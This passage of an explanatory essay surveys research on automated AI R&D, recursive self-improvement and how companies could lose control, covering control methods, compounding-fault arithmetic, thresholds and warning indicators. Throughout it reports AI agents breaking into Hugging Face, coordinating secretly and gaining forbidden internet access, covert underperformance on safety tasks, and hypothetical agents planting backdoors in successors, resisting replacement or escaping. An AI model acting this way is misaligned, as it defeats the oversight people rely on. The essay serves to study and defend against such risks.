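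The calculation depends on very uncertain estimates. For two of the three areas, the 90 percent interval includes values of *r* well below 1. The historical data also come from years when computing power grew rapidly, so some gains attributed to researchers' ideas may have depended on more chips, which would make *r* too high. Leaving out advances in post-training could make it too low. The model also omits limits on computing power and data, and it assumes that AI has already automated all the research.

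Naam agrees with Chan, Winter and colleagues that today's productivity gains are below the threshold for an explosion, but they disagree about how far below. Chan, Winter and colleagues think that newer systems are probably approaching it. Even if Naam's estimate of a fivefold to tenfold gap is right, its importance depends on how quickly the loop is getting stronger. The gap would close after the loop's strength doubled two to four times, which could take a few years or decades. METR's November finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks does not settle how quickly that is happening. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity reports that some sceptics attribute Anthropic's gains to its spending on computing power, which is growing even faster.

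Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence. He argues that a system trained to predict text does not acquire an adequate model of the physical world and cannot plan reliably. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system that would instead learn to predict the consequences of its actions and choose actions that keep a penalty score low. Engineers would set part of that score permanently, so training could not change it.

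If LeCun is right, automated research on language models would mostly refine a method with a limited future. That would make a runaway loop less likely, unless the automated researchers found a better method. The limits of language models would do less to protect human control, because a model can cause serious trouble without human-level intelligence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, ran on language models.

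### Control without a person at every step

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect people to approve every action an AI system takes. They think this would remove much of the benefit of automation, and that the reviewer would either approve actions without properly checking them or lose out to a less safe competitor. They prefer methods that engineers and security specialists have developed for other complex systems.

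A company could give an AI agent that runs training experiments access only to the data and machines it needs, a principle called least privilege. A circuit breaker could stop the agent automatically if it used too much computing power. The company could keep earlier versions of the code so that staff can reverse the agent's changes. Auditors could examine the system before it starts and at regular intervals, and monitoring programs could alert a person when something looks wrong. Simpler and more reliable AI systems could also help supervise more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human jobs to consist of this kind of control, much as factory work moved from manual labour towards operating and checking machines.

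The approach doesn't require anyone to prove that an AI system has good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. They expect organisations to test a system in less important work before trusting it with serious decisions. They know that a system could behave well during testing and badly later, but they see deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, and better AI also makes deception easier to detect.

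The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that control can be sufficient without alignment. The disagreement depends partly on Narayanan and Kapoor's assumption that AI systems will not be meaningfully more capable than people working with AI. If that assumption is wrong, people may be unable to tell whether the controls still work.

Companies must also want to maintain the controls. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where Waymo had a strong safety record and did well, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They contrast this with social media, where harms are hard to trace to a particular product and regulators have been slow to act. AI research has some of the same difficulty. If a bad scoring rule makes a model less honest and that model helps train the next one, people outside the company may struggle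 to trace the harm to the rule.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could be a collection of services, each performing a limited task with limited resources, rather than a single agent with long-term goals. He thought people could control AI more easily if companies built it this way. In AI research, one service might propose model designs, another might generate training data, and a third might test the results. People would decide what to develop and use. Together, the services could produce better and better AI without any of them having the goal of improving itself.

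*The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, from Drexler's newsletter AI Prospects, describes something similar in current research, where gains come from many separate tools and accumulate gradually. For example, better methods for choosing a model's training settings often make the search at least ten times more efficient than trying every combination. AI systems increasingly help improve these tools, but people still connect the parts of the process.

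Drexler's proposal shows that automated research doesn't have to mean handing a company to one powerful agent. But companies have moved partly in the other direction, giving general-purpose agents broad goals and letting the agents choose how to reach them. Dividing work among many agents is also not enough if the agents can get around the divisions. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had assigned about 1,200 agents to work in isolation from one another, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board and gained internet access they were not supposed to have. Services like those Drexler describes would need limits that hold even when an agent finds a reason to cross them.

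### Authority needs its own evidence

Slow progress would not guarantee that people stay in control. Suppose a shortage of chips keeps AI improving at its present pace for ten years, and during that time a company lets agents choose the experiments, review each other's code and write the summaries that managers approve. Even without an intelligence explosion, and even if Naam is right about the feedback loop, the managers might no longer understand the research well enough to notice or correct faults.

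People could also keep control even if progress were fast. A company might use AI to do its research ten times faster but require a group of experts to approve every large training run. If the experts understood the results, had enough time to review them and sometimes said no, they would still have authority. The company would move more slowly than its technology allowed, and competitors would pressure it to shorten the reviews.

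Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that self-improvement could undermine their view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they argued that even self-improving AI would face limits outside its own design, but conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if researchers achieved recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan described their framework as correct "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs.

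By September 2026, Narayanan was arguing that the human bottleneck is "essential for remaining in control". He thinks people don't have to take part in every task, but the process needs enough points where they can oversee it, along with investment in human understanding and AI control. He thinks this could break down with fully recursive self-improvement, and that it would be better to regulate that closed loop than to limit computing power. In 2025 he and Kapoor had predicted that people would stay in control mainly because of market forces, with regulation in support. That may not be enough in AI research, because Amdahl's law suggests that a company gains more from removing the last human steps as its AI gets faster.

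## The view that control could be lost once AI builds its successors

If a company removes the last human steps from its research, its current model will build the next one. Some researchers think people could lose control of AI at that stage, or gradually on the way there. This could happen even if today's models aren't hostile. It would be enough for a developer to let a model with an undetected fault build its successor when few people are still involved who could catch the fault.

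Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report for Apollo Research, that people could lose control once AI builds its successors. They use "handoff" to mean delegating AI R&D inside a company to AI agents, which covers doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions about it. Handoff is complete when agents develop their own successors and no person directs, reviews or authorises the work. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe much the same danger but focus mainly on what happens if progress also accelerates sharply.

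### How a fault could pass from one model to the next

Developers cannot verify that a model is aligned. No known training method reliably gives a model the goals its developer intended. Behavioural tests are a poor way to check for alignment, since standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. AI companies largely accept this. Pistillo and colleagues quote OpenAI as admitting that it does not yet know "how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

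Companies delegate the work anyway, because waiting for people slows them down. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend about 80 percent of their time idle, waiting for human input. It also expects that an early advantage could grow into a lasting lead once frontier models help build their successors. A Reuters explainer in TimesLIVE compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all might prefer to slow down together but each fears falling behind if it slows down alone. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes one professor as saying that when people become the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

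A misaligned agent could then influence the training of its successor. Suppose a company asks an agent to prepare the examples that teach the next model which answers deserve a high score. The agent could favour answers that only sound honest over ones that are. It could also plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the new model behave differently, or write safety tests that miss the new model's faults. The new model would seem more capable and pass the company's tests, so the company would give it more of the work. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle", in which each generation inherits its builder's faults and is more able to act on them.

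This step is the most speculative part of the argument. The 2026 incidents show agents breaking into outside systems, not corrupting a successor's training. Pistillo and colleagues do cite an OpenAI report of covert underperformance on safety research tasks. Such behaviour could delay the repair of a fault even if it didn't affect the next model's training. A fault could also spread unintentionally, because a model that has learned to produce work that merely looks good may write training examples with the same weakness.

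Human checks weaken as the volume of work grows and people increasingly see only the work that AI reviewers refer to them. The tasks also become harder to judge as they become more abstract. An engineer can measure whether an agent has made a program run faster, but if an agent recommends a new model design, the engineer may not be able to tell whether it is the best design or just the hardest one to monitor. People still set research priorities, but Pistillo and colleagues add that an agent in charge of them could spend computing power on improving its own hacking skills or approve safety experiments that waste resources.

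### The arithmetic of compounding

A small risk in each generation of models could add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation has a 5 percent chance of acquiring a serious fault that nobody detects, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the first four generations has one is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19 percent. Over twelve generations it is 46 percent. A company that builds a generation every four months would need four years for twelve of them, or two years if automation doubled its pace.

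In reality the generations would not be independent, because a company reuses its methods and tests. In the extreme case, any fault would come from a method the company uses for every model. The chance of ever building a faulty model would then stay at 5 percent no matter how many generations the company built, but if one model were faulty, all of them would be.

The calculation also ignores repair. Let *q* be the chance that a sound model's successor is faulty, and let *r* be the chance that a faulty model's successor is sound. (This *r* is a repair rate and has nothing to do with the *r* in the growth model of Chan, Winter and colleagues.) If *f* is the share of generations that are faulty, *f* settles at the level where new faults appear as often as old ones disappear:

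*q* × (1 − *f*) = *r* × *f*, so *f* = *q*/(*q* + *r*).

The table keeps *q* at 5 percent, starts from a sound model, and varies only the repair rate.

| Repair rate *r* | Chance that the twelfth generation is faulty | Long-run share of faulty generations |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 5% |
| 45% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 19% | 20% |
| 5% | 36% | 50% |
| 1% | 44% | 83% |

In the top row, models do not inherit faults, so every generation has a 5 percent chance of being faulty, whether or not its builder was faulty. A company might come close to this if it trained each model from scratch and people wrote new scoring rules each time. A misaligned builder might also fail to pass on its goals, because it would face the same unsolved alignment problem as its developers. But it could more easily make a successor that serves nobody's intentions, or leave an existing fault in place.

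In the bottom rows, faults rarely appear but almost never go away. At a repair rate of 5 percent, a fault lasts 20 generations on average. When repair is this rare, better training alone has a limited effect. With *r* at 1 percent, halving *q* reduces the long-run share of faulty generations only from 83 to 71 percent.

The dispute is therefore largely about whether the repair rate falls as people withdraw. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Simon Lermen (2026) gives several reasons to expect that it will. People who watch a reliable automated process tend to stop checking it carefully. Frequent false alarms make them less attentive, and even after a correct alarm they still have to work out how to fix the problem. Lermen also expects automation to speed up work on capabilities more than work on alignment, so new abilities could arrive faster than repairs. A computer can check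 whether code runs or a proof is correct, which gives an automated researcher a clear score to improve. Researchers have no comparable score for whether a model would deceive them, and they still disagree about what some of the goals of alignment mean.

A well-aligned AI builder might instead inspect far more of the training process than people can and find faults they would miss. Chan, Winter and colleagues accept that AI could speed up safety research, and note that AI systems have already beaten human experts on one safety research problem, which is how to use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Researchers can score the results on that problem, so it is a weaker test of whether AI can do the alignment work that Lermen expects to lag behind.

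Even a trustworthy builder would mostly lower *q*, since its successors would be less likely to go wrong. The repair rate measures what happens after a faulty model has taken over the work. To raise that rate, a company needs something sound outside the faulty model, such as an older system it still trusts, an independent team of agents, or people who understand the process. Adding more agents to the review may make little difference if they all come from the same faulty model.

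The formula also assumes that repair always remains possible. Lermen warns of a model capable enough to resist correction and prevent its own replacement, so that developers could no longer retrain it, pause it or return to an earlier model. If each faulty generation had a 2 percent chance (again an invented number) of becoming permanent in this way, the chance of a permanent failure over twelve generations would be about 2 percent with a repair rate of 45 percent, and about 6 percent with a repair rate of 1 percent.

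Nobody has measured *q* or *r* for real models, and both would probably change as the models improved. A faulty model could cause a loss of control only if it also had the ability to do serious harm and the opportunity to use it.

### Slow erosion and sudden acceleration

People could lose control slowly. Pistillo and colleagues stress that the danger does not depend on recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion and could begin with today's systems. They think there is a significant chance that a company will eventually, and unknowingly, hand its research to a misaligned agent, but they do not estimate the probability.

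In the slow version, each step may look reasonable. Lermen points out that an automated researcher seeking efficiency might adopt a design in which a model reasons in internal numerical states instead of words. The new model would be cheaper or more capable, and nobody would have tried to hide anything, but the company would lose the written reasoning that its monitors now read. After enough changes like this, managers could still have the authority to stop the agents but no way of knowing when to use it.

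In the fast version, AI progress accelerates so sharply that people can't keep up even if they try. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On one benchmark of AI research, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a working day for a person. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The estimate could be off by about tenfold in either direction, and it assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's. Even the low end, 2 million, is far more than the thousands of researchers a frontier company employs.

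Lermen makes a similar calculation for reading. Ten thousand agents that each produce 1,000 tokens a second would generate nearly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading for 40 hours a week would read about 100 million words a day, so the agents would write roughly 10,000 times as much as the people could read. If the number of agents grew with the world's computing capacity, which has been doubling about every seven months, that ratio would reach about a million by 2030.

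People can oversee AI research by checking samples and summaries rather than reading everything, just as nobody reads a model's whole training corpus. But at this volume AI systems would have to write the summaries, so people would depend on those systems to report problems. An intelligence explosion would also shorten the time between a model that matches human researchers and one that far surpasses them, so developers would have little chance to study one generation before the next arrived.

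Naam's argument that the feedback loop is weak counts against a fast loss of control but not a slow one. Slow erosion leaves more time to reverse course, by hiring reviewers or taking decisions back from agents, but someone has to recognise the need. A company could also go through both, with years of slow erosion leaving few people able to respond when progress suddenly speeds up.

### The wider risks of an intelligence explosion

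Chan, Winter and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and other technologies years or decades sooner, but they worry that it would also bring threats faster than society could prepare for them.

Defences could keep pace with attacks in cybersecurity, where both sides can use AI to write software, although some organisations may be slow to install fixes. Defence is harder in biology. AI might help design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine, distribute it and give it to one patient at a time.

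Besides corrupting their successors, misaligned AI systems could escape the computers meant to contain them. Chan, Winter and colleagues think more capable versions of the agents that attacked Hugging Face might form lasting networks outside their developer's control. In the extreme case, AI systems could marginalise humanity or cause its extinction.

A model could threaten people without hating them. TimesLIVE explains the usual reasoning with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable system reasons to acquire resources and to resist shutdown, because it can't finish its task once someone switches it off. This reasoning is strongest for a system that pursues one goal over a long period, and applies less clearly to a collection of limited services like the one Drexler proposed.

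An intelligence explosion could also concentrate power even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Companies, states and branches of government can restrain one another only while none of them can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre the rest. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and its rivals might threaten to strike before that happened. Later, a leader who had automated the main functions of government would need fewer people's cooperation to seize power, and perfectly obedient AI might make this easier.

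Chan, Winter and colleagues do not assign probabilities to these outcomes. They accept that AI might surpass people in mathematics and hacking long before it does so in most other fields, which would give society more time. New technologies would still need physical experiments, factories and regulatory approval. Rivals might also obtain similar AI soon enough to preserve some balance of power. The researchers argue for preparation because the possible harm is severe and governments would have little time to prepare once an explosion began.

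### Warnings and stated probabilities

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years working on pre-training at OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He wrote that people who build AI sincerely believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he did not give a probability.

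Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds, and was not clearly on track to find one. He considers the risk from present models low. Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* reports that he is worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he says is happening faster than Anthropic expected. This puts his view closer to the fast version.

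Samuel Marks leads Anthropic's research on scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. He said an outcome as bad as extinction could come within the next few years, but he gave no figure either. He added that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

Hubinger's estimate is a personal judgement, and he did not publish a calculation behind it. It also differs from the chance of losing control, because it leaves out a future in which people survive but can no longer direct AI, and it may include extinction through deliberate misuse. Another widely quoted estimate is Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's 60 percent chance that AI R&D takes place with no human involvement by the end of 2028. It doesn't measure the chance that this research would go wrong.

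Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders have little means of checking such warnings. Critics suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations or to attract rules that would burden smaller competitors. Greed is a poor explanation in Coxon's case, because he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. But sincere insiders can be wrong. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Cal Newport recalls hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away.

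Field and colleagues interviewed a wider range of researchers in August and September 2025. Their 25 participants included 11 current or former researchers at frontier companies and nine academics. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. (Bodkin and colleagues' figure of 14, from the same study, counts those who ranked it as a serious or primary risk.) In 18 interviews, participants said automation would amplify other AI risks, and in 17 they worried that development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it.

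Many of them were concerned even though they were not convinced that an explosion would happen. In 16 interviews, participants expressed doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds. At least 11 of the 25 must therefore have had such doubts and still considered automated research among the gravest risks. One researcher at a frontier company expected gradual change rather than a single day when somebody got self-improvement to work. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

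The study doesn't show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. They found some participants through personal networks and recommendations, and seven through published work on topics such as recursive self-improvement and intelligence explosions. The interviews took place before the 2026 security incidents and the sharp rise in AI-led research at Anthropic, so some participants may have changed their minds.

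People at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The participants' explanations for this split give reasons to doubt both groups. Company researchers see progress firsthand, but companies attract believers and need to impress investors. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and some fear that taking an intelligence explosion seriously would hurt their reputation. So agreement among colleagues at Anthropic is weaker evidence than the same agreement among independent researchers would be, even though those colleagues can see models that outsiders cannot.

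## Where the point of losing control might lie

A company has to know what to look for to act in time, whether people lose control slowly or suddenly. Researchers and companies have proposed several markers. Most of them measure something that might accompany a loss of control, such as heavy automation or very fast progress, because control itself is hard to measure.

### Automation and speed

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two thresholds, which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from research, industry, civil society and government. The paper calls the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action".

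One threshold is the point at which AI agents automate most of a company's research and engineering, meaning that the company would lose more productivity by giving up the agents than by laying off half of its engineers and researchers. Companies are unlikely to test this directly, so managers would have to estimate both losses. Clymer and colleagues suggest tracking how much code agents write, whether they can do tasks that take researchers weeks, and how helpful technical staff find the agents.

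Like the AL0 to AL5 scale, the automation threshold would measure how much a company depends on its agents, but not how well people check the agents' work.

AI agents cross the other threshold, rapid improvement, if they can quickly reach catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year, with little computing power and little human help. Capabilities are catastrophic if they are enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. "Little" computing power means less than 100 times what frontier developers use for training at the time, and "little" help means a handful of people with generic technical skills. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that AI may never cross this threshold.

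This threshold is most useful for judging what could happen if a model leaked, since thieves could make it far more dangerous without hiring a research team. It is less useful for judging whether the developer is in control, because the developer's safeguards might hold after its agents cross the threshold or fail well before they reach it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold that the company can reach in two ways. Its models might become able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. Or one year might bring as much AI progress as two years at the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research.

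The normal rate is either the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research or the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations, whichever is higher. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the speed would mean an 81-fold gain in one year.

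In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it means double the overall progress in AI capabilities, not double the productivity of its researchers. The two can differ because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for chips. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic told the US securities regulator in a November filing that it may soon meet this definition.

To apply the threshold, Anthropic has to know how fast progress would have been without AI, and how much of the difference comes from additional chips and staff. It has already struggled to apply an earlier threshold for automating entry-level research. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. METR concluded in May that the staff survey in Anthropic's February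 risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing. So a threshold can become harder to measure as a company approaches it. A threshold based on speed would also miss a gradual loss of oversight.

*Research Acceleration* (September 2026) gives March 2028 as OpenAI's target for having an automated AI researcher. The target is for a capability, and OpenAI does not present it as the point where people lose control. Pistillo and colleagues compare such a system with an agent that only makes code run faster on AI chips. That agent can affect how efficiently a model runs, while an automated researcher could influence how the company both trains and tests its next model. The target is therefore a rough date for when a fault in one system might affect the whole process of training and testing. But OpenAI could withhold authority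 from the system after 2028, or give too much authority to weaker agents before then.

### Authority and control

The handoff to AI agents is a marker based on who does the work, reviews it and makes the decisions. Pistillo and colleagues divide decision-making into setting direction, such as choosing research questions and experiments, and authorising steps that could do severe or lasting damage if they were wrong. These steps include costly training runs and weakening the oversight of agents. The handoff is complete only when agents have both the ability and the authority to do the work, review it and make the decisions without people.

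This test separates a company that has very capable agents from one that has stopped supervising them. However, the handoff is complete only at a late stage, and a company could keep it incomplete on paper indefinitely by having one manager sign every request without reading it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, in 86 percent of cases, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people would have chosen that option anyway, but it suggests that a person can formally make a decision that an agent has largely determined.

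Company-wide averages can also hide that agents have fully taken over one part of the research. Suppose a company has ten lines of research, and agents lead every task in one of them. The company could truthfully report that people take part in most of its work. But if that one line designs scoring rules, agents are already influencing every future model. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report such cases separately.

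*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that most writing on the subject does not explain what control is. The paper defines it as the ability to set attainable goals whose outcome is not already certain, and to achieve them reliably. Power over other things is not enough, since, in the paper's example, a farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will still go hungry. People can also lose control without an AI gaining it, because disruption alone can stop them from getting what they want.

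Chin and colleagues think control requires four things:

- People must be able to set goals and change them.
- They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening.
- They need enough different ways of responding to the problems they face, which cyberneticists call requisite variety.
- The goals of each part of the system must fit well enough with the goals of the whole.

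An AI company could fail on any of these. For instance, if it could respond to a misbehaving agent only by shutting down an entire computing cluster, it would have very little variety in its responses, and managers might hesitate to act on a small fault.

The point at which control is lost also depends on who loses it and over what. An engineer can lose control of an experiment while managers still control whether to train the next model. The managers might control both while the public has no influence over either. This is one reason the proposed markers fall at different moments. Handoff concerns the people inside a company, while the rapid-improvement threshold mostly concerns the danger to everyone else.

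### Degrees of loss

Stix and colleagues propose three degrees to describe how bad a loss of control is: deviation, bounded loss and strict loss. They developed these by reviewing 130 works, in which they found 40 scenarios involving a loss of control. Only 12 scenarios had enough detail to estimate the economic damage, which the researchers use as a stand-in for both severity and persistence.

The line between a deviation and a bounded loss is about $1.4 billion in damage, a threshold taken from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks and adjusted for inflation. Damage in the 12 scenarios ranges from about $30 billion to $550 trillion, so none is a deviation. Four of the scenarios involve extinction.

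Because the same estimate is used for severity and persistence, a disaster that people could stop in an hour gets the same persistence score as an equally costly one that takes a year to stop. Stix and colleagues accept that economic damage may not be the perfect measure.

The dollar threshold doesn't settle how to classify real events either. Pistillo and colleagues, who include all four people who wrote the earlier report, call the 2026 security incidents the first real-world bounded losses of control. They give no damage estimate and seem to base the label on how much harm such events could do.

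The degrees are useful for comparing disasters and planning a response, but they don't show when control was lost. A company may already be unable to repair a corrupted training run that hasn't yet hurt anyone or caused economic damage.

Interrupting harm also doesn't undo it. Stix and colleagues compare interruption to stopping a row of falling dominoes without standing the fallen ones back up. A company that has stopped a faulty model may still have no sound model to replace it.

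### One flawed training change

People may not lose control at a single point, because control involves four abilities that a company could lose at different times: noticing a fault, understanding it, stopping the system, and restoring a sound earlier state.

Suppose a company trains models to do research, and a program scores them by rerunning the experiments they report. An AI agent proposes having another AI score the reports instead, because this is much cheaper. A model could then get a high score by writing a convincing report about an experiment that failed, even if the agent didn't intend to allow this.

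In the table, "no" means that the company could not do something within a few days, although it might manage with months of work.

| Week | What happens | Notice | Understand | Stop | Restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | An engineer approves the change. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | The engineer who built the old scoring program leaves, and agents rewrite the surrounding code. | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
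| 6 | The company stops its weekly reruns of sample experiments because the scores look excellent. | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 12 | A routine clean-up deletes the last saved model from before the change. | No | No | Yes | No |
| 20 | Outside researchers fail to reproduce a safety result that the company relied on. | Yes | No | Yes | No |

At the start, an engineer could compare the two scoring methods on a few hundred reports, see that they disagreed, and reject the change with little effort. After week 3, the weekly reruns still show that some reported results are false, but nobody can quickly trace the problem to the scoring rule. The company could still return to an older model without understanding the cause, as long as it went back far enough.

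After week 6, managers can cancel the training at any time but have no reason to. When outsiders expose the problem in week 20, the company can stop using the model but must train a replacement. Unless someone works out what went wrong, the replacement will learn from the same scoring rule.

None of the proposed markers has to change during these 20 weeks. The company could stay on either side of the automation threshold. It doesn't need an automated AI researcher, and progress can continue at its normal rate. The handoff is incomplete because an engineer approved the change and managers could still stop the training. The damage may never exceed $1.4 billion.

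*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes about 30 general ways that supervision of an AI system can fail. In one, a supervisor sees what the system is doing but does not recognise it as harmful. Staff could make that mistake in week 3 by treating the failed reruns as ordinary experimental noise. In another, past success makes the supervisor so confident that they stop checking, as the company does in week 6. The researchers used a language model to help generate about 250 specific scenarios and then to condense them, so the list does not show how often these possible failures occur.

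A company could also lose the abilities in a different order. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI did not end the run for another two and a half hours. They call such a delay "a window of temporary, unintentional Handoff". If an agent copied itself to an outside machine, staff might understand exactly what had happened and still have sound models of their own, but be unable to stop the copy.

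### Acting before harm is visible

In the invented case, the harm becomes visible eight weeks after the company has lost its last sound model. The deadline for noticing the fault comes even earlier, because people need time to investigate and agree on a response. If *T* is the last date on which a sound earlier state exists and *d* is the time needed to respond, someone has to notice the fault by

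*T* − *d*.

With *T* at week 12 and a response time of three weeks, the deadline is week 9. But the company stopped its reruns in week 6, so week 6 was its last realistic chance to find the fault. That was 14 weeks before anyone outside the company saw a problem.

Faster development brings this deadline forward disproportionately. If everything except the response happened twice as fast, the company would delete its last sound model in week 6 and would have to notice the fault by week 3 instead of week 9.

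Anthropic recognises in its policy that the decisive moment can come before the damage. It asks developers to show that their AI systems won't carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the chance of a later catastrophe. It adds that irreversible sabotage would generally be sabotage that nobody notices. This is reasonable while a sound earlier state exists, because people who notice the sabotage can reverse it by returning to that state. After week 12 in the invented case, noticing the sabotage would no longer be enough to reverse it.

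Stix and colleagues also describe a "state of vulnerability" that precedes any harm, in which AI systems have, or could get, enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control if something triggered it. Society could remain in this state for a long time without an incident and mistake that for safety.

### Warning signs

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, February 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, takes its approach from intelligence agencies, which use it to warn of major threats. The report defines an "indicator" as a behaviour that could, in theory, signal a coming loss of control, and an "indication" as documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred.

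The report proposes seven indicators. Four are scheming, manipulation, deception and efforts by an AI system to preserve itself. The others are acquiring resources without permission, pursuing a goal that worked in training but is wrong in new situations, and gradually drifting away from aligned behaviour. The evidence then determines a warning level:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No observed indicators |
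| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Multiple incidents with a consistent pattern across different deployments or uses |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, and measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, and harm at scale |

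Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that all seven indicators had already appeared in experiments, research or real use, so seeing one is no longer much of a warning. The important questions are how often they occur, where, and with what effect. The levels help people answer these questions and give engineers and policymakers a common vocabulary. But they depend on someone observing the behaviour. The flawed training change would not have raised the level before week 20, and Level 5 describes a loss of control that has largely happened. The distinction between tests and real use can also break down, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test.

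A usable warning sign has to appear before *T* − *d* and separate real faults from normal work. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 training changes have a serious flaw, and the sign appears for 80 percent of flawed changes and 10 percent of sound ones. It would flag 8 flawed changes and 99 sound ones, so only about 7 percent of the warnings would be correct. If the sign appeared for just 1 percent of sound changes, about 45 percent would be correct, and reviewers would be much more likely to keep taking the warnings seriously.

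People also need to be able to check the sign without relying on the AI system they suspect. In the invented case, the new scores can't serve as a warning because the flaw raises them, but the weekly reruns would have revealed the problem. People must also agree in advance what to do when the sign appears, because otherwise discussing the response adds to *d*.

A company can meet these conditions more easily by testing its staff's abilities than by waiting for an AI system to misbehave. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws, such as a code change with a backdoor, and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. They would also measure how long people take to fix a problem after a monitor flags it, and treat a sudden increase as a warning. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test staff's understanding. To test the remaining abilities,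 a company could practise shutting down a large run and regularly check that it can still rebuild an older model from saved data.

Such tests can reveal a weakness before a real fault does damage. But Pistillo and colleagues warn that tests with planted flaws probably overstate how well reviewers do in practice, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Reviewers may also find it easier to recognise a planted flaw, which somebody had to think of, than a fault nobody expected.

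## How much of AI development AI systems now do

Any marker based on automation or speed requires a figure for how much of the research AI does or how much it speeds the research up. Until November 2026, nearly all such figures came from AI companies themselves. The main exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which the nonprofit published on 5 November after eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's staff and internal data.

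### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time on its assessment of Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about 15 interviews and studied internal benchmark scores, the computing power used to train models, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration met often with METR and ran analyses for it. The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld information in a few cases. METR took no payment, but it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis.

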